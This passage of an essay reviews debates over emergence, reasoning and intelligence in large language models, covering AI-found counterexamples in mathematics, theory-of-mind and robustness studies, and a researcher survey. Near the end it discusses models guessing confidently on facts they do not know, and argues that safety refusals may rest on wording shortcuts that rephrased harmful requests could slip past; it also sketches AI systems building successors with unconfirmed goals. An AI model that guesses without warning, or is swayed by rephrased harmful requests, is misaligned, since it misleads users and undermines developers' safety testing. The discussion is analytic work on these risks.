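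In-context learning itself also needs explaining, because it was one of the original examples of emergence. The 2021 report that introduced the term "foundation model" described GPT-3's few-shot learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Rogers and Luccioni trace this ability to data as well, citing experiments which suggest that it develops only in models trained on sequences similar in structure to the prompts.

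### What complexity science would require

Scientists used the word "emergence" long before LLMs existed. Engineers can predict how water will flow from a few quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking every molecule. For Krakauer and colleagues, a property is emergent only if a system has reorganised so that a shorter, higher-level description like this works. They do not require the property to appear suddenly.

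They name five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case. New organisation may arise as the system grows, or as it passes through something like a phase transition. The system may compress what it has learned, or find a small set of building blocks it can combine to represent everything else. What it learns on one task may also carry over to others.

Emergence is harder to judge in LLMs than in water. Water's complex behaviour comes from interactions between molecules that follow simple rules, whereas training puts a huge amount of human knowledge into an LLM by adjusting its weights individually. High test scores and sudden jumps in performance are therefore poor evidence of emergence. A program also improves suddenly when a programmer adds the last loop it needs to run, and nobody would call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to look inside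 the network for the higher-level variables that produce its behaviour.

Krakauer and colleagues consider OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, one of the best candidates for emergence. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, though nobody had shown it one. But another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

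Rogers and Luccioni use a less demanding standard when they discuss emergence in philosophy. The standard example is a tornado, which consists of dust and debris but behaves in ways that dust does not. They are willing to call LLMs emergent in this sense because nobody can yet explain what a model encodes by looking at its weights. But they add that the same is true of a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative, so the label doesn't distinguish LLMs from much simpler models. Krakauer and colleagues' test is more useful to a scientist because meeting it requires a discovery about the network, whereas our inability to understand the weights may be temporary. But their test doesn't measure danger, since a model could do great harm with a large collection of rules of thumb.

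### New mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 are a hard test of Rogers' claim that nobody has shown that LLMs generalise beyond their training data, because the models gave previously unknown answers.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics.

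The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each point of a grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. After rescaling, some differences between these numbers have length one, and having more of these differences gives each point more neighbours at unit distance. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, in which the number of unit-length differences grows fast enough to produce more unit distances than the grid does. It then projected a bounded part of each system onto the plane.

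*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, explains and simplifies the proof and traces most of its ingredients to earlier work. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, and others had used them to design error-correcting codes. Letting the number systems grow without limit was a new step in this problem.

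One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping certain prime factors small. Gowers guesses the full list is fairly short. He was relieved the model had disproved the conjecture, since he thinks a proof would have required a major new idea. But he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation", and he doesn't expect progress to stall. Another of the nine, Arul Shankar, thinks the paper shows that AI models can already have "original ingenious ideas".

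The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It held that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains a counterexample in three dimensions. The map can be reversed near every point but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse as a whole.

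Checking this takes a short calculation, but finding the map was much harder. For the local condition to hold, 1,329 coefficients must cancel, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker. They report that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

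Tao later explained the map as multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. This explanation also uses familiar ideas, but mathematicians worked it out only after they had the answer.

Some "new" proofs by AI turn out to be already known. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two young men announced on Christmas morning in 2025 that an LLM had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, someone found that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Rogers is right that apparent novelty needs checking. But the unit distance problem was among the best known in its field, and most experts believed the opposite of what the model proved. There was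 also no known counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Fable could have copied.

The two models still don't clearly meet the strict definition of emergence, because both had learned from a great deal of mathematics and the unit distance proof draws on ideas that were already published. By that standard, human mathematicians don't show emergence either, since they also learn mathematics before they discover any. In a survey reported in Rogers' slides, most of the 220 NLP researchers and doctoral students understood "emergence" as something like generalisation and did not believe that LLMs have it. In that sense of the word, their scepticism is now out of date, because LLMs can combine what they have learned into correct results that were not in their training data, including some that experts had sought for decades.

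### Whether the case for catastrophe needs emergence

One argument for catastrophic risk does depend on emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that emergence matters for safety because larger models might one day master dangerous capabilities without warning. Their findings weaken this argument. If skill at each step of a task rises smoothly, a developer who measures the steps may notice a dangerous capability developing before the model masters it.

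But many harmful tasks are all or nothing, like Wei's sum. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes 3% of its attacks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A real attacker can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a company that tests only complete attacks could judge a model nearly harmless shortly before a modestly better model completes many of them. Wei hopes for work that would make such changes predictable, because emergence "includes risks as well as abilities".

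Most of the advocates' case does not depend on emergence. A model that learned to write malicious software from examples on the web is as dangerous as one that worked it out unaided. The argument about AI systems building their successors depends only on the systems becoming very capable and developers being unable to confirm the systems' goals. Even smooth progress towards that point could be too fast for governments to respond to.

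Rogers and Luccioni's chess example even gives the advocates a reason to worry. If training a model is an expensive way to find out what is on the web, developers will sometimes discover that the web contains instructions for doing harm. A model's ability can therefore surprise them even if it came from the training data.

The best counter-argument is that a learned ability has a source, and a developer who knows the source can remove it. For instance, a company that did not want its model to help hackers could leave cyberattack material out of the training data.

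But the model might still be good at hacking. The filter could miss a lot of relevant text, or a model that understands software well might work out how to attack it. To prevent the latter, the developer would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. If the developer releases the weights, other people can also fine-tune the model on the missing material.

Removing data and then testing for the ability is also close to the experiment that Rogers' strict definition requires. If outsiders could inspect what the developer removed and kept, they could begin to tell how much of any remaining skill came from attack material that the filters missed and how much from general knowledge of programming. Better filters could catch more of the attack material, but they would do little about skill that comes from general programming knowledge. For that, a developer would have to rely on other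 safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model.

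## Whether language models understand, reason or are intelligent

A correct answer does not show how a model reached it, even if nobody had answered the question before. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Rogers and two colleagues addressed this problem by setting out what a language system would have to do for anyone to credit it with a human reader's competence.

### A three-part test

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, point out that "understanding" lacks a clear enough definition even for people, and they consider the word arguably misleading for machines. They would rather ask whether a model finds its information and draws its inferences in valid ways. By their definition, a system has "human-level competence" at a task if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

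1. It does the task correctly.
2. It relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant.
3. It does so consistently when the inputs change in ways that would not trouble such a speaker.

The second condition allows patterns that people have never noticed, as long as experts would accept them afterwards. A system could meet it by predicting patients' health from an unknown drug interaction, but not from a chance correlation with the release dates of Marvel films.

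Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried this on five BERT-family models, which they fine-tuned for two reading skills. One was comparison, such as working out which of two films came out earlier from a text that gives both dates. The other was coreference, working out whom a word like "he" refers to. They then altered the questions or texts so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing "earlier" with "later" in a comparison question.

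Altering the comparison questions barely lowered the score of the best model, RoBERTa-large, from 99.4 to 98.9 out of 100. The score measures how closely a model's answers overlap with the right ones. Altering the coreference questions lowered RoBERTa-large's score from 92.0 to 70.7. Its comparison score also fell, to 77.2, when the team used comparison words absent from the fine-tuning questions. The smallest model had an even narrower skill, correctly answering 87% of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older", which were common in training, and 28% of the others.

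The second condition was the hardest to check. The team used two methods to estimate which words had influenced an answer, and the methods disagreed about whether larger models relied more or less on the relevant words. Even though the researchers could freely inspect these open models, nobody could reliably apply the full definition. The convincing results came from changing the questions and observing how the models responded.

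### Shortcuts and sensitivity to wording

The smallest model's dependence on a few familiar words is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model answers correctly by using accidental patterns in the data instead of the skill a test is meant to measure. Rogers and Luccioni use shortcut learning to dispute the claim that LLMs are robust, meaning that they keep working on inputs unlike their training data.

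They concede that LLMs are an improvement on the rule-based programs of early AI because unfamiliar input no longer makes the whole system fail. But they argue that when a model solves a problem and then fails on an altered version, it has probably learned a narrow trick that doesn't transfer. Very large datasets are almost certain to contain patterns that encourage such tricks.

Slight changes in the phrasing of a prompt, which would make little difference to a person, can also lead an LLM to give a very different answer. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 LLMs in which every model was sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the choice and number of examples in it.

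Rogers and Luccioni accept that an engineer may call a model "robust" and mean only that it is "sufficiently useful in practice". But they say this depends on the inputs resembling the training data, and in most applications they eventually won't. People start discussing new topics, language changes, and the right answers to factual questions go out of date. This is a sensible warning to anyone deploying a model, but it is harder to turn into a scientific claim about LLMs, because when a model has learned from much of the web, nobody can say exactly which inputs are unlike its training data.

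### The dispute over "sparks" of general intelligence

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. To rule out memorized answers, they wrote new test questions, checked them against public web data and tried altered versions. They also concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe and feel.

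Psychologists often test this ability with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally's belief is now false will say that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

Rogers and Luccioni call the *Sparks* paper perhaps the most striking example of their point that "new" test questions may not be new to the model. Searching the public web can't show that a question is new, because OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on material that was never public, such as the trickiest test cases that thousands of researchers had submitted to GPT-3. Their argument about shortcuts also applies, since a model could pass many stories like Sally's just by answering that whoever left the room is mistaken.

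They cite two studies that reached the opposite conclusion about theory of mind. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues tested GPT-3 in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), before *Sparks* appeared, and added results for GPT-4 on 30 March 2023. On questions about where characters thought an object was, with two possible answers, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. It scored 79% on questions about everyday social situations, within ten points of human performance, but Sap and colleagues warn that those questions may have been in its training data.

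*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested the suspicion that models rely on shortcuts. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on standard stories in which someone moves an object. It scored 0% when the container was transparent, so that the character could see where the object had gone, and 0% when the object was on a container instead of in it. Shapira and colleagues add that the *Sparks* claim about theory of mind rested on ten examples.

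That is strong evidence that GPT-4 often followed a familiar script, but weaker evidence that it had no grasp of beliefs, because the test required it to choose an answer without first working through the story. Shapira and colleagues also hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, but many adults might not meet that standard either.

Later results were more favourable to GPT-4. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony. In another study, by Michal Kosinski, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

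Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several of them on newly written stories with changes like those that had caused earlier models to fail. Claude with reasoning got full marks on ten of the fourteen. Without reasoning, it got 70% of the marks on those ten. It got no marks on the other four either way.

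In one of those four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But Adu would presumably see the flower on coming back, which De Haan and colleagues think is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. GPT-4 had failed on the same kind of change to the task three years earlier. So reasoning made the models much more robust but did not remove this weakness, though fourteen stories are too few to show how common it is.

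### What researchers mean by intelligence

The *Sparks* dispute also involved a word that researchers seldom define. Rogers and three colleagues therefore asked researchers what they meant by it, between November 2024 and January 2025. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, report 303 complete responses from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Respondents chose which criteria mattered to their own idea of intelligence, and which ones current LLM-based systems lacked:

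| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

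The survey defined generalization as handling new types of data and situations, adaptability as making sense of new environments or tasks, and reasoning as logical inference. Researchers in different fields and occupations mostly chose the same criteria.

In a survey by Højer and colleagues, 29% of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 60% doubted that future systems based on similar technology would be. Among the animals and machines the survey asked about, LLM-based systems came between ants and amoebas.

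Views on whether current systems are intelligent varied by career stage. About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers said they are, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Senior researchers may have seen more hype come and go, or they may be more attached to older methods, but the survey can't separate these explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in their views on future systems.

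Only 16.2% of respondents named creating intelligent technology as a research goal. These respondents were more likely than the others to see intelligence in both current and future systems. This fits Rogers' suspicion that people's aims influence their judgement, but it is equally consistent with people choosing to build intelligent machines because they already think it possible.

The sample is limited because respondents volunteered, most were academics in Europe and North America, and many people quit after the background questions. Højer and colleagues also required respondents to mark each criterion as present or absent, although several objected that intelligence comes in degrees. The answers about what systems lack are especially doubtful, since 47% did not list embodiment as something the systems lack, even though they are software with no body. Above all, the survey measured opinion,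 and it closed well before the models of 2026 appeared.

### The leading criteria against the evidence of 2026

Opinions about whether language models reason have held up worst. AFP reported in July 2026, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV. The contest sets new problems each year and requires proofs, so a system can't pass by remembering the answers, though it can draw on techniques from earlier contests. Solving these problems counts as reasoning under the survey's definition, which is logical inference.

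The evidence on generalization and adaptability is mixed. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

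Memorisation seems to explain much of this. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could reproduce the rest almost word for word, and the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version. The human scores on real riddles can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. But the models' poor results on the easier questions are the kind of failure Rogers' third condition is meant to detect.

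However, Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still handled most of the altered riddles correctly. The weakness therefore varies between models and may shrink with extended reasoning.

Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems also used to reliably lower a model's score. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, lost only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 problems altered this way.

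Typing errors still do more harm. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered well-known benchmarks without changing their meaning. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging changes to words, such as typos or split words, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5. Paraphrasing the questions barely affected Opus. A single type of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, so a narrow lead on a leaderboard is a weak basis for choosing a model.

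GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning in that study, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score on a sample of 100 questions by 14.7 percentage points in thinking mode, a larger drop than in standard mode. A likely cause is that the model receives a misspelled word as a different series of tokens. People who read past typos without noticing would not expect this failure.

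Newer models have different blind spots. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a November study that included GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, found that models largely solved plain riddles. In the main comparison, 17 of the 193 puzzles went unsolved by all nine models, and the typical failures were puzzles that hide information in the way they are presented. Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the puzzles overall, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed. Some puzzles are harder than others, but this overlap still makes a second model a less independent check than it may seem.

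Models also differ in what they do when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures leave out the questions a model got right, so they are not overall error rates. The wide range suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable in LLMs, but a model that guesses on half of what it doesn't know gives users little warning of its mistakes.

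### Whether the inner process matters

Both AI enthusiasts and AI-risk advocates can reply that the argument about understanding is irrelevant, since a proof is valid and malicious software does damage however the model produced it. De Haan and colleagues adopt a version of this view, treating a model as having a skill if it acts as if it does. The reply is right about what a system can achieve at its best, because even someone who denied that the Olympiad systems "really" reason would have to plan for machines that can do what those systems did.

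Rogers and Luccioni argue that without knowing how a model gets its answers, nobody can specify which untested uses are safe. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the standard stories, which would have led most people to expect a good score on the versions with a transparent box, but it got none of those right. Such failures matter most where errors are serious and hard to spot, as in medical advice, and less in mathematics or programming when a proof checker or a good set of tests can catch the mistakes.

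Researchers can also find failures without knowing how a model reaches its answers. In Rogers' 2022 study, attempts to identify which words the models relied on gave conflicting results, but altering the questions revealed failures. A developer can run such tests on a large scale with the kinds of input a product will receive, though they cover only the changes someone thought to try.

Shortcuts also matter for catastrophic risk, because a model's good behaviour may depend on them. If a model has learned to refuse harmful requests because of how they are usually worded, a developer's safety tests may be poor evidence of how it will respond to requests in an unfamiliar form. Rogers has not made this argument, but it follows from her third condition, and it gives AI-risk advocates a reason to want the same kind of evidence she does.
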